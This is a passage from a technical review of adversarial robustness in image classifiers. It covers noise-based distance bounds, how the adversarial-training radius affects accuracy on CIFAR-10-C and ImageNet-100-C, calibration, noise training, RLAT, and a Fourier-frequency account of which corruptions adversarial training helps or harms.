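The inequality has the same right-hand side as the linear formula, but it limits only the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, while the linear formula gives the distance from the clean image. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 lie beyond that distance, so the error rate is again 1%, and the typical noisy copy is less than 0.2 from an error. Yet the clean image is 5.7 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the linear formula predicts.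 For clean images, the claim that noise errors imply nearby adversarial examples therefore depends on measurements of real networks, not on the theorem.

Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound. For each test image they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD on each, and took the median distance to an error. The medians were close to the maximum the bound allows. Ford and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gained its robustness around noisy images mainly by making fewer errors in noise. A better attack could find nearer errors, which would put the networks further below the maximum.

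Under the theorem, noisy images can be far from the nearest error only if errors in noise are very rare, which is hard to achieve even by training on the noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network this way at σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. When they trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. By the linear formula, each of those images has an error within 0.31, well below the L2 radius of 0.5.

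The theorem doesn't seem to extend to clean images, because ordinary photographs don't appear to be packed closely enough for test errors to force adversarial examples to exist. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves such a bound for artificial data, using points drawn from a high-dimensional sphere. For real images, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searches for a region that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and has as few others as possible nearby. Enlarging the best region found by 8/255 in L-infinity distance raised its share only to 6.3%. A classifier that failed only on the original region would therefore have a robust accuracy of 93.7%, although Prescott and colleagues caution that there may be no algorithm that can learn such a classifier.

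A theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), likewise treats results of this kind as a warning about geometry, but one that probably can't explain practical adversarial examples alone. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives an account that doesn't involve test error. It studies the "perceptual manifold", roughly the region of image space that a network assigns to a class. Among selected ImageNet models from RobustBench, those with higher L-infinity robust accuracy tended to have perceptual manifolds with fewer effective dimensions. This is a correlation across a small number of models, and it doesn't yet explain how they behave in noise.

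### Other corruptions and the L-infinity ball

The derivation for a linear classifier assumes that the noise has zero mean and the same standard deviation σ in every direction, including along w. It fails for corruptions such as fog, which has neither property. The fog's clouds are smooth, so neighbouring pixels change together, and the code that adds the fog also reduces the original image's contrast.

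If a corruption is at least roughly Gaussian, the formula still works after two changes. Let m be the average change that the corruption makes to the image, and let s be the standard deviation of the corruption along w. Then

$$d=w\cdot m-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For Gaussian noise, w·m is zero and s equals σ for every classifier. For fog, w·m and s both depend on w, so classifiers with the same error rate can have very different distances to the nearest error. If a classifier relies on fine detail, fog hardly moves the image along w because it is smooth, and the classifier may do well in fog even when an error is very close to the image. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved a similar relation for zero-mean Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations. They extended their results to classifiers whose boundaries are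 roughly flat near the image.

Prescott and colleagues also extended the isoperimetric inequality to correlated Gaussian noise. Their bound for L2 distance replaces σ with the largest standard deviation in any direction, so it is much weaker for smooth corruptions, which concentrate their variance in a few directions. Suppose noise with the same L2 norm as the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C has almost all of its variance spread evenly over 30 directions. The standard deviation in each is then about 1, and a 1% error rate guarantees only that half of the noisy images are within about 2.4 of an error, compared with 0.23 for ordinary Gaussian noise.

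Contrast and defocus blur have no random part, so the classifier is either right or wrong on a given image at a given severity, and there is no error rate to put into the formula. A mistake shows only that an error exists at the distance of the corrupted image. For the strongest contrast change in CIFAR-10-C, that distance averages 9.5, so a mistake doesn't show whether there are errors inside the usual L2 ball of radius 0.5. For the mildest defocus blur, the distance averages 0.43, so many of the mistakes are themselves errors inside that ball. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made their network worse on fog and contrast, and they left the reasons to future work.

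Changing the attacker's limit from L2 to L-infinity causes a different problem, because the distance to the nearest error then also depends on the direction of w. For a half-space, the L-infinity distance equals the L2 distance divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. On CIFAR-10 this sum ranges from 1, if the classifier uses a single pixel value, to 55.4, if it weights all 3,072 equally. In the example with 1% errors at σ = 0.1, the nearest error may therefore be anywhere from about 1/255 to 59/255 away per pixel value. If w points in a random direction, the sum is about 44 by a result of Franceschi and colleagues, and the distance is about 1.3/255. Most linear classifiers with that error rate would thus fail easily at the usual limit of 8/255, but a few would not.

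In the version of the theorem that Prescott and colleagues proved for L-infinity distance, at least half of the noisy images are still guaranteed to lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and μ is the error rate on the noisy images. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 59/255. The error rate would have to reach about 38% to reduce it to 8/255.

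Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network can have L-infinity robustness without noise robustness. Their example was the network that Mądry and colleagues had released for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for a standard network. With pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, it was 27.5% against 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. This erases every change too small to cross the threshold, which is a good defence against an attacker with a tight limit on how much each pixel can change. Gaussian noise has no such limit. If the threshold is at 0.5, noise at σ = 0.3 turns about 5% of black pixels white and the same share of white pixels black.

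### Corruption tests as a check on gradient masking

Ford and colleagues proposed using noise to test defences against adversarial attacks. Some defences stop PGD from finding errors only by making its gradients useless, which is called gradient masking. A noise test can still find those errors because it needs no gradients. If a defence had really moved the errors farther from the inputs, the half-space picture suggests that accuracy in noise should also improve.

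Researchers tested several published ImageNet defences that others had already broken and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These included compressing the input as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, random resizing and padding, and using a network to remove suspected perturbations. But training on noise raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on the Gaussian noise corruption from 40.3% to 67.5%, so the test can detect large improvements. The developers of the broken defences could have run it with little effort before publication.

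The check can still reject a good defence or pass a bad one. It would have rejected the MNIST network, whose protection against small L-infinity changes was real. It could pass a defence like adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked copy. This method made a network steadier under mild random changes but gave little protection against a determined attacker. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced an ImageNet network with this defence to 0.6% accuracy using attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may give some real robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed. Yet when the designers of ImageNet-P tested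 a smaller network on their sequences of gradually changing pictures, it changed its answers 41% less often with the defence than without it.

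## How the training radius and norm affect corruption accuracy

By 2020 researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, beat a standard network on average across CIFAR-10-C, although it did worse on fog and contrast. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reported the reverse on ImageNet-C. A published ResNet-50 with L-infinity adversarial training classified 29.1% of the corrupted images correctly, against 39.2% for a standard ResNet-50. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%.

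Both groups tested adversarially trained networks from other researchers, who had already chosen the training radius. A poor result could therefore mean that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions, or only that the radius was wrong. Rusak and colleagues' own results give some support to the second explanation. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on clean images, compared with 75.2% for the standard one, which was a larger drop than on corrupted images. To find out how much the radius matters, Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks at many radii.

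### The radius sweep on CIFAR-10

Most of their networks were ResNet-18s, which are fairly small. They trained each one for 150 epochs on the CIFAR-10 training set, and in the adversarial runs they attacked every training image. They otherwise altered the images only with random flips and crops, so nothing else in the training imitated a corruption. The L-infinity radii ranged from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and the L2 radii from 0.01 to 1.

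Standard training gave a corruption accuracy of 74.6%. L-infinity adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%, but training at the usual 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%. Ford and colleagues had found a gain at 8/255, and Kireev and colleagues attributed the difference to Ford and colleagues' larger network and other training settings. At 8/255, then, even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the network and training settings.

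The L2 results followed a similar curve. The table gives the accuracy over all 15 corruptions and, for comparison, on brightness alone, which barely reduces a standard network's accuracy.

| L2 radius in training | All 15 corruptions | Brightness only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 74.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| 0.05 | 81.9% | 93.0% |
| 0.08 | 83.1% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 92.0% |
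| 0.15 | 83.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.2 | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 79.0% |

The best training radius was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5, though radii from 0.08 to 0.2 did almost as well. Even a radius of 0.01 raised corruption accuracy by 3.6 points.

Kireev and colleagues explain the fall at larger radii by the loss of clean accuracy. Corruption accuracy equals clean accuracy minus the average damage that corruptions do. For the standard network this is 95.1% minus 20.5 points. For the L2 network at radius 0.1 it is 93.6% minus 10.2 points, so training at that radius halves the damage and costs only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. At larger radii the bargain gets worse. The brightness column is a rough guide to accuracy on easy images, and the gap between the two columns shrinks from 18.7 points with standard training to 8.6 at radius 0.1, 6.0 at 0.5 and 5.3 at 1. Larger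 radii thus go on reducing the extra damage from harder corruptions, but beyond about 0.1 they cost more on easy images than they save on hard ones. (The best radius also differs between corruptions, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise.)

Keeping some unaltered images in each training batch could also protect clean accuracy, and Kireev and colleagues tried this with L-infinity training. Batches with 75% attacked images did about as well as batches with 100%, and batches with 50% or 25% did worse. Apparently the radius was already small enough that little clean accuracy was left to recover.

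### Comparing the two norms

The best L-infinity and L2 radii look very different, but they describe perturbations of similar strength. If the loss L is roughly linear near an image x, the worst allowed perturbation raises it to about

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2\ \ \text{(L2)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1\ \ \text{(L-infinity)}.$$

Here ε is the radius, ‖∇L‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a random direction, that sum is about 44 times the length. If gradients are spread out in the same way, an L-infinity radius of 1/255 should act like an L2 radius of about 44/255, or 0.17, and an L-infinity radius of 8/255 should act like an L2 radius of about 1.4.

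The measured accuracies fit this conversion fairly well. L-infinity training at 1/255 gave 82.7%, and L2 training at 0.15 and 0.2 gave 83.3% and 82.9%. L-infinity training at 8/255 gave 73.8%, about the same as L2 training at 1, though this match may be partly luck because the linear approximation is poor at that distance. Most of the difference between good and bad results therefore comes from perturbation size rather than the norm.

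L2 training still seems slightly better when each norm is used at its best radius. It led by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C with the ResNet-18, and by the same margin when Kireev and colleagues repeated the search with WRN-28-10, a much wider network. Accuracy on the wider network was 75.6% with standard training, 84.8% with L-infinity training and 85.5% with L2 training. The gap was also 0.7 points in a third comparison, on larger photographs, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for a single result.

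The linear formula also suggests a simpler method. If small-radius adversarial training only penalises large gradients, adding that penalty directly to the loss should work as well. Kireev and colleagues tried this, tuning the penalty's strength separately, and reached a corruption accuracy between 78% and 79%. The gain was less than half of that from L2 adversarial training, so the formula must leave out something important.

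Any benefit from such small perturbations is also surprising, because the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an L2 norm about 55 times the best L2 training radius. Yet L2 training at radius 0.1 raised average accuracy most on the strongest corruptions, from 57.9% to 71.8%, and least on the mildest, from 87.6% to 91.1%. Kireev and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the one in the half-space picture, but note that their corruptions are far more varied than Gaussian noise.

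### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure this, Kireev and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

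On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 16.6% for the standard network, 10.8% for the best L-infinity network and 10.5% for the best L2 network. On clean images, the adversarially trained networks had slightly higher error, at 3.9% and 3.7%, compared with 2.9% for the standard network.

All the CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident. A simple remedy is temperature rescaling, which divides the ten class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Kireev and colleagues chose the constant for each network using only clean images. Calibration error on corrupted images fell to 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the L2 network, so adversarial training improved calibration beyond what rescaling alone achieved.

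Calibration kept improving at radii where accuracy was already falling. This is not a reason to prefer a large radius, because a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 but cannot distinguish between the classes.

### Why noise training can overfit to one noise level

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images is simpler than attacking them. Kireev and colleagues got 80.5% corruption accuracy when they added noise with σ = 0.05 to every image, and 85.0% when they added noise with σ = 0.1 to only half of each batch. Clean accuracy also improved, from 92.5% to 93.2%.

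The reason is the nearly constant length of Gaussian noise, about σ√n for an image with n values. Training on it amounts to lowering the average loss on a thin shell:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(x+\eta)\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}_{\lVert\rho\rVert_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}}\big[L(x+\rho)\big].$$

For σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the shell has a radius of 2.77. If every training image has noise, the network isn't trained on the clean image at the centre or on mildly noisy images between the centre and the shell, and the objective doesn't require it to classify them well.

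Kireev and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The network trained only on noisy images had its lowest loss just below σ = 0.05 and did worse at both lower and higher noise levels, including on clean images. They call this σ-overfitting, because the network has learned one strength of noise as well as one type. Leaving half of each batch clean largely removes the problem on CIFAR-10 but only partly removes it on larger images, where the network trained this way had a loss at σ = 0.2 about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45.

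Adversarial training did not show this pattern. In principle, it minimises the highest loss anywhere in the ball, which guarantees a low loss at every point inside if that maximum is low, including at the clean image in the centre. But the one-step attack that Kireev and colleagues used puts every perturbation on the ball's surface, so the guarantee depends on the network behaving smoothly inside the ball. They think the size of the perturbations probably matters too. A step of 0.1 leaves an image almost unchanged, while their two noise settings moved it by about 2.77 and 5.54. If this is right, adversarial training at a small radius avoids the problem partly because its images are nearly clean.

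The half-clean noise method scores higher than L2 adversarial training (85.0% against 83.4%), but it trains on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 test corruptions and resembles two others. On the remaining 12, both methods average about 84%, compared with about 80% for standard training. Adversarial training therefore matches well-tuned noise training on these 12 corruptions without training on any random noise.

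Rusak and colleagues introduced the half-clean scheme on ImageNet, where earlier attempts to train on noise had helped little or not at all. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with noise at various levels. The best level was σ = 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%.

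Adversarial noise training is a compromise between random and adversarial perturbations. A second network learns to generate the kind of noise that causes the most errors, and the classifier trains on that noise. The second network controls the distribution of the random values but must draw them independently at each pixel, so it can't tailor a pattern to a particular picture. This method raised accuracy on corruptions outside the noise group to 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than training with well-tuned Gaussian noise.

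### Perceptual adversarial training and AdvProp

Kireev and colleagues also wanted to train against the worst perturbation within a given distance on LPIPS, the network-based perceptual scale. Finding it requires a lot of computation because there is no simple formula for returning an image to the permitted region after each step. An existing method, Fast PAT, handles this approximately with a ten-step attack. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Fast PAT took 9.4 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training.

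Their alternative is relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, or RLAT. Suppose that LPIPS used only one layer. Write φ(x) for the network's values at that layer and h for the rest of the network, so that the class scores are h(φ(x)). The original problem is to find a change δ to the image that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

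RLAT changes the layer's values directly, by an amount $\tilde\delta$:

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\ L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

This drops the requirement that some real image must produce the altered values. Each limit is now an ordinary L2 ball, and one gradient step is enough. The full method perturbs the image and the values at five deeper levels of the network, with a separate limit for each. Training takes 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for L2 adversarial training.

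RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for L2 training and 80.6% for Fast PAT. Three RLAT runs with different random seeds averaged 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the lead over L2 training is small but probably real.

RLAT also adds to the gains from data augmentation. AugMix applies several random chains of simple image operations and blends the results. It gave 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C alone, and adding RLAT raised this to 88.5%. An optional term in AugMix's loss penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same picture. With that term, AugMix scored 88.6% alone and 89.6% with RLAT. Much of this gain is not specific to the perceptual method, since AugMix with plain L2 training reached 88.3% without the extra term and 89.0% with it.

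AdvProp, an earlier method, is meant to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by treating clean and attacked images separately. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale values using the averages and spreads of the current batch. Attacked images have different averages from clean ones. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* that AdvProp gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers, and that the network is more accurate with the clean-image layers than a standard network is on ImageNet and several of its variants.

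In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, AdvProp had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary L-infinity training and 95.1% for the standard network. Its corruption accuracy was 82.9%, only 0.2 points above ordinary L-infinity training at its best radius. AdvProp can take up to 50% longer to train, so it is worth using mainly when clean accuracy is important.

### The smaller gain on ImageNet-100

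Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiments on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. They used this subset because searching over radii on all of ImageNet would have required too much computation. The table compares the results on the two datasets, using the best setting found for each method.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
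|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise, all images | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise, half of images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

L2 training raised accuracy by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 0.9 on ImageNet-100-C. The ImageNet-100-C gain came entirely from the stronger corruptions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.9% at severity 5 but fell slightly, from 70.9% to 70.1%, at severity 1. The calibration benefit also mostly disappeared. L-infinity training increased calibration error from 10.0% to 12.4%, and the L2 network's small advantage vanished after temperature rescaling.

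The network's limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the same ResNet-18 gained nearly eight points when trained with noise on half of its images. A more likely reason is the size of the corruptions relative to the training radius. An ImageNet-100 image has 150,528 values, so even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, with σ = 0.08, has an L2 length of about 31. Kireev and colleagues found that the best L2 radius was well below 0.2, so this noise is at least 150 times as long. In CIFAR-10-C, the mildest Gaussian noise is only about 22 times as long as the best radius. The half-space argument is therefore less convincing for ImageNet-100.

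Raising the radius doesn't solve the problem, because clean accuracy then falls too far. For example, a larger network that the developers of Fast PAT trained on ImageNet-100 had the best severity-5 accuracy of the plain adversarial methods, at 29.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.5% and its overall corruption accuracy was 45.2%, below that of standard training. Networks tolerate random noise better than worst-case perturbations of the same length, so noise training can use much larger perturbations. This may be why noise training does so much better on large images, although its score on ImageNet-100-C also benefits from the noise corruptions in the test.

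Rusak and colleagues' finding still largely holds after the ImageNet-100 results. A suitable radius avoids the large loss they saw in published networks, but it improves corruption accuracy by only about one point.

### How far the result extends

The best networks in the sweep are not robust in the usual sense. Kireev and colleagues note that protection against attackers doesn't extend far beyond the training radius, so a network trained at 1/255 shouldn't be expected to withstand attacks at 8/255. The ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 should withstand such attacks better, but it did no better on corruptions than a standard network. The sweep is therefore good evidence that training on small adversarial perturbations helps with corruptions, but not that a classifier built to resist strong attacks will also cope with blur or snow.

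The scores may also be slightly too high, because Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its accuracy on the same 15 corruptions they reported. When they checked this by choosing again with the four extra corruptions, the radius changed only for L-infinity training on ImageNet-100, where the final accuracy stayed at 47.7%. However, those four corruptions belong to the same families as the main 15, so the choice still used some knowledge of the test.

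The repeat with WRN-28-10 suggests that the gain is not limited to small networks. It doesn't show which radius would be best for a network trained on millions of additional or synthetic images. If the extra data reduced the loss of clean accuracy, a larger radius might become worthwhile.

Later work supports the idea that training on random perturbations of a single size and type is a poor choice. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained three kinds of network on random, non-adversarial changes limited in various norms. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, random L2 changes of length up to 1 lowered the average error by 3.7 points on all 19 corruptions, but by only 1.2 points on the corruptions other than noise. Random L-infinity changes of up to 0.02, or about 5/255, lowered these errors by 2.7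 and 0.3 points respectively.

Making the changes larger mostly helped with noise. On CIFAR-100, one network's error outside the noise group was 46.2% with standard training, 45.7% with L2 changes of up to 1 and 46.4% with L2 changes of up to 2.5. A mixture of three norms at ten sizes each worked much better, cutting the average error on the two CIFAR datasets by 13.0 points overall and by 4.8 points outside the noise group. As with adversarial training, the benefit was much smaller on larger pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs, the single L2 and L-infinity settings made the average error slightly worse, and the mixture reduced it by only 2.8 points.

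Many comparisons still use one radius for every method. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, sets the radius for adversarial training at 8/255 on every dataset except MNIST. A shared radius is reasonable for comparing defences against a fixed threat, but it could easily mislead when comparing corruption accuracy. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, reports beating ordinary adversarial training by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 19 corruptions. In Kireev and colleagues' sweep, changing the L2 radius alone moved the score by almost ten points. A lead of half a point is therefore weak evidence that one method is better for corruptions, unless each has been tuned to its own best radius.

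## Which corruptions adversarial training helps and which it harms

The public network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained at 8/255 averaged 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 76.3% for a standard network. Ford and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the standard network on all the noise corruptions they report and on three of five blurs, but much less accurate on fog and contrast.

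| Severity | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.73% | 86.65% | 94.90% | 86.75% |
| 2 | 94.22% | 84.59% | 94.75% | 84.65% |
| 3 | 93.67% | 82.09% | 93.98% | 79.16% |
| 4 | 92.51% | 76.40% | 91.69% | 68.41% |
| 5 | 85.66% | 55.29% | 76.58% | 44.17% |

At severity 1, the adversarially trained network is about eight points behind on both corruptions, roughly the same gap as on clean images. The gap widens to more than 30 points at severity 5.

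Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The table shows their results on 15 corruptions, averaged over severities. They used speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. The low-pass network, discussed below, had standard training on images with the fine detail filtered out.

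| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Change | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | +23.4 | 87.7% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | +15.0 | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | +14.5 | 60.0% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | +12.1 | 91.6% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | +11.4 | 75.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | +9.4 | 89.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | +5.3 | 84.1% |
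| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 82.8% | +2.3 | 89.9% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.3 | 86.1% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | −1.0 | 90.6% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% | −2.5 | 86.9% |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0% | 81.8% | −4.3 | 88.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | −5.3 | 69.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | −7.9 | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | −17.3 | 81.9% |
| Clean images | 96.3% | 87.3% | −9.0 | 92.4% |

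The adversarially trained network's scores almost match those in Ford and colleagues' paper, so it is probably the same network. But the standard network is different and scores much lower on contrast (82.3%, against 92.2% for Ford and colleagues'). Adversarial training therefore lowers the average contrast score by about 5 points here and 15 points in Ford and colleagues' comparison, while it lowers the average fog score by about 17 points in both. The fog result seems reliable, but the size of the contrast loss depends a good deal on the standard network used for comparison.

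### Images as sums of waves

Yin and colleagues' explanation uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Take one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, a grid of 32 × 32 values. A wave on this grid is a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes:

$$U(m,n)=A\cos\!\big(2\pi(um+vn)/32-\varphi\big).$$

Here m and n are the row and column of a pixel, A is the strength of the wave, and φ sets where the stripes begin. u and v count how many times the pattern repeats down and across the image. With u = 0 and v = 1, the image has one broad light band beside one broad dark band. Raising v to 16 makes the columns alternate between light and dark, the finest pattern the grid can hold. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves carry edges and texture.

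The transform finds how much of each wave an image x contains:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{31}\sum_{n=0}^{31}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/32}.$$

Each F(u,v) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of the stripes. F(0,0) is the sum of all the pixel values, so it depends only on the average brightness. Adding the waves back together restores the image exactly. The image's spectrum is a plot of the magnitudes, usually with the lowest frequencies in the middle. In natural images, most of the strength is at low frequencies.

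To get the spectrum of a corruption C, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean image X from the corrupted one, transform the difference, and average the magnitudes over the test images:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\,|F(C(X)-X)(u,v)|\,\big].$$

The contrast corruption keeps a share c of each pixel's difference from the average colour, so it subtracts (1 − c) times that difference. The subtracted part has the same spectrum as the image, scaled by (1 − c) and without the F(0,0) term, so it is mostly low-frequency. Fog is also mostly low-frequency because its clouds are smooth. Gaussian noise has the same expected strength at every frequency, but it is a high-frequency corruption relative to natural images, which contain little fine detail. The difference between a blurred image and the clean one is largely the fine detail that blur removes.

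Some papers classify blur as a low-frequency corruption. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Gaussian blur as its example of one, presumably because a blurred image retains mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues instead classify corruptions by the frequencies they change, which groups blur with noise.

They also reduce each spectrum to one number, the share of the corruption's energy at high frequencies:

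$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert_2^2}.$$

The filter H keeps a square of 27 × 27 waves around the highest frequency and deletes the rest. Without clipping, Gaussian noise would have a high-frequency share of about 71%, because the filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 waves. A wave counts as high-frequency only if it repeats at least three times both down and across the image, so even very fine vertical stripes count as low-frequency.

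### Sensitivity to each frequency

Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad structure. This would make the network more robust to corruptions that spoil fine detail but less robust to those that alter broad structure. Both kinds of information are useful for classification. Networks they trained on heavily filtered ImageNet images reached over 30% accuracy using only broad structure, which looks like blobs of colour, and about 50% using only fine detail that is almost invisible to people.

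Their main test is the Fourier heat map, which shows the frequencies at which a network is fragile. For each frequency, they add a single wave to each colour channel of an image, with a random sign and an L2 length of 4, and measure the error rate on 1,000 test images. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more robust at high frequencies but slightly worse at the very lowest. Training on Gaussian noise had much the same effect.

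A second test used random noise filtered to a chosen band of frequencies and rescaled to an L2 length of 8. When the noise contained only the nine lowest-frequency waves, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, it made far more errors than either. This is good evidence that frequency matters, because the length of the noise was fixed.

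Yin and colleagues plotted the change in accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption against the corruption's share of high-frequency energy and fitted a straight line for each network. Adversarial training, noise training and a low-pass filter tended to raise accuracy on high-frequency corruptions and lower it on low-frequency ones. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but most on the high-frequency ones.

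Figures from Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, allow a rough check with other networks. They list 19 corruptions in order of a low-frequency score. In one dimension, the score is

$$B_{\text{low}}=\prod_i M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where M_i is the strength at frequency i, and the exponent α_i falls evenly from 1 at the lowest frequency to −1 at the highest. For a ResNet-18 with L-infinity adversarial training at 8/255, the rank correlation between high-frequency content and the change in accuracy works out at about 0.85.

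The standard network's error rate on each corruption predicts the change in accuracy almost as well as the corruption's frequency content does, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a network with fairly even accuracy across corruptions will gain most where the standard network was worst. Chan and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored between 69% and 78% on 17 of the 19 corruptions, but only 56.4% on fog and 41.2% on contrast. A correlation across corruptions is therefore weaker evidence for the frequency explanation than the tests with filtered noise are.

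Being low-frequency isn't enough to make a corruption especially harmful to an adversarially trained network. Brightness and saturation are among the four most low-frequency corruptions on Chan and colleagues' list, but the adversarially trained network was only 15.6 and 13.0 points behind the standard one on them. It was already 13.8 points behind on clean images, so these corruptions added little or nothing to the gap. On fog and contrast, it was 29.9 and 33.9 points behind.

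### Does reliance on broad structure cause the pattern?

Yin and colleagues used PGD to attack a standard network and an adversarially trained one, then computed the frequency spectra of the successful perturbations. As the explanation predicts, perturbations against the standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like natural images.

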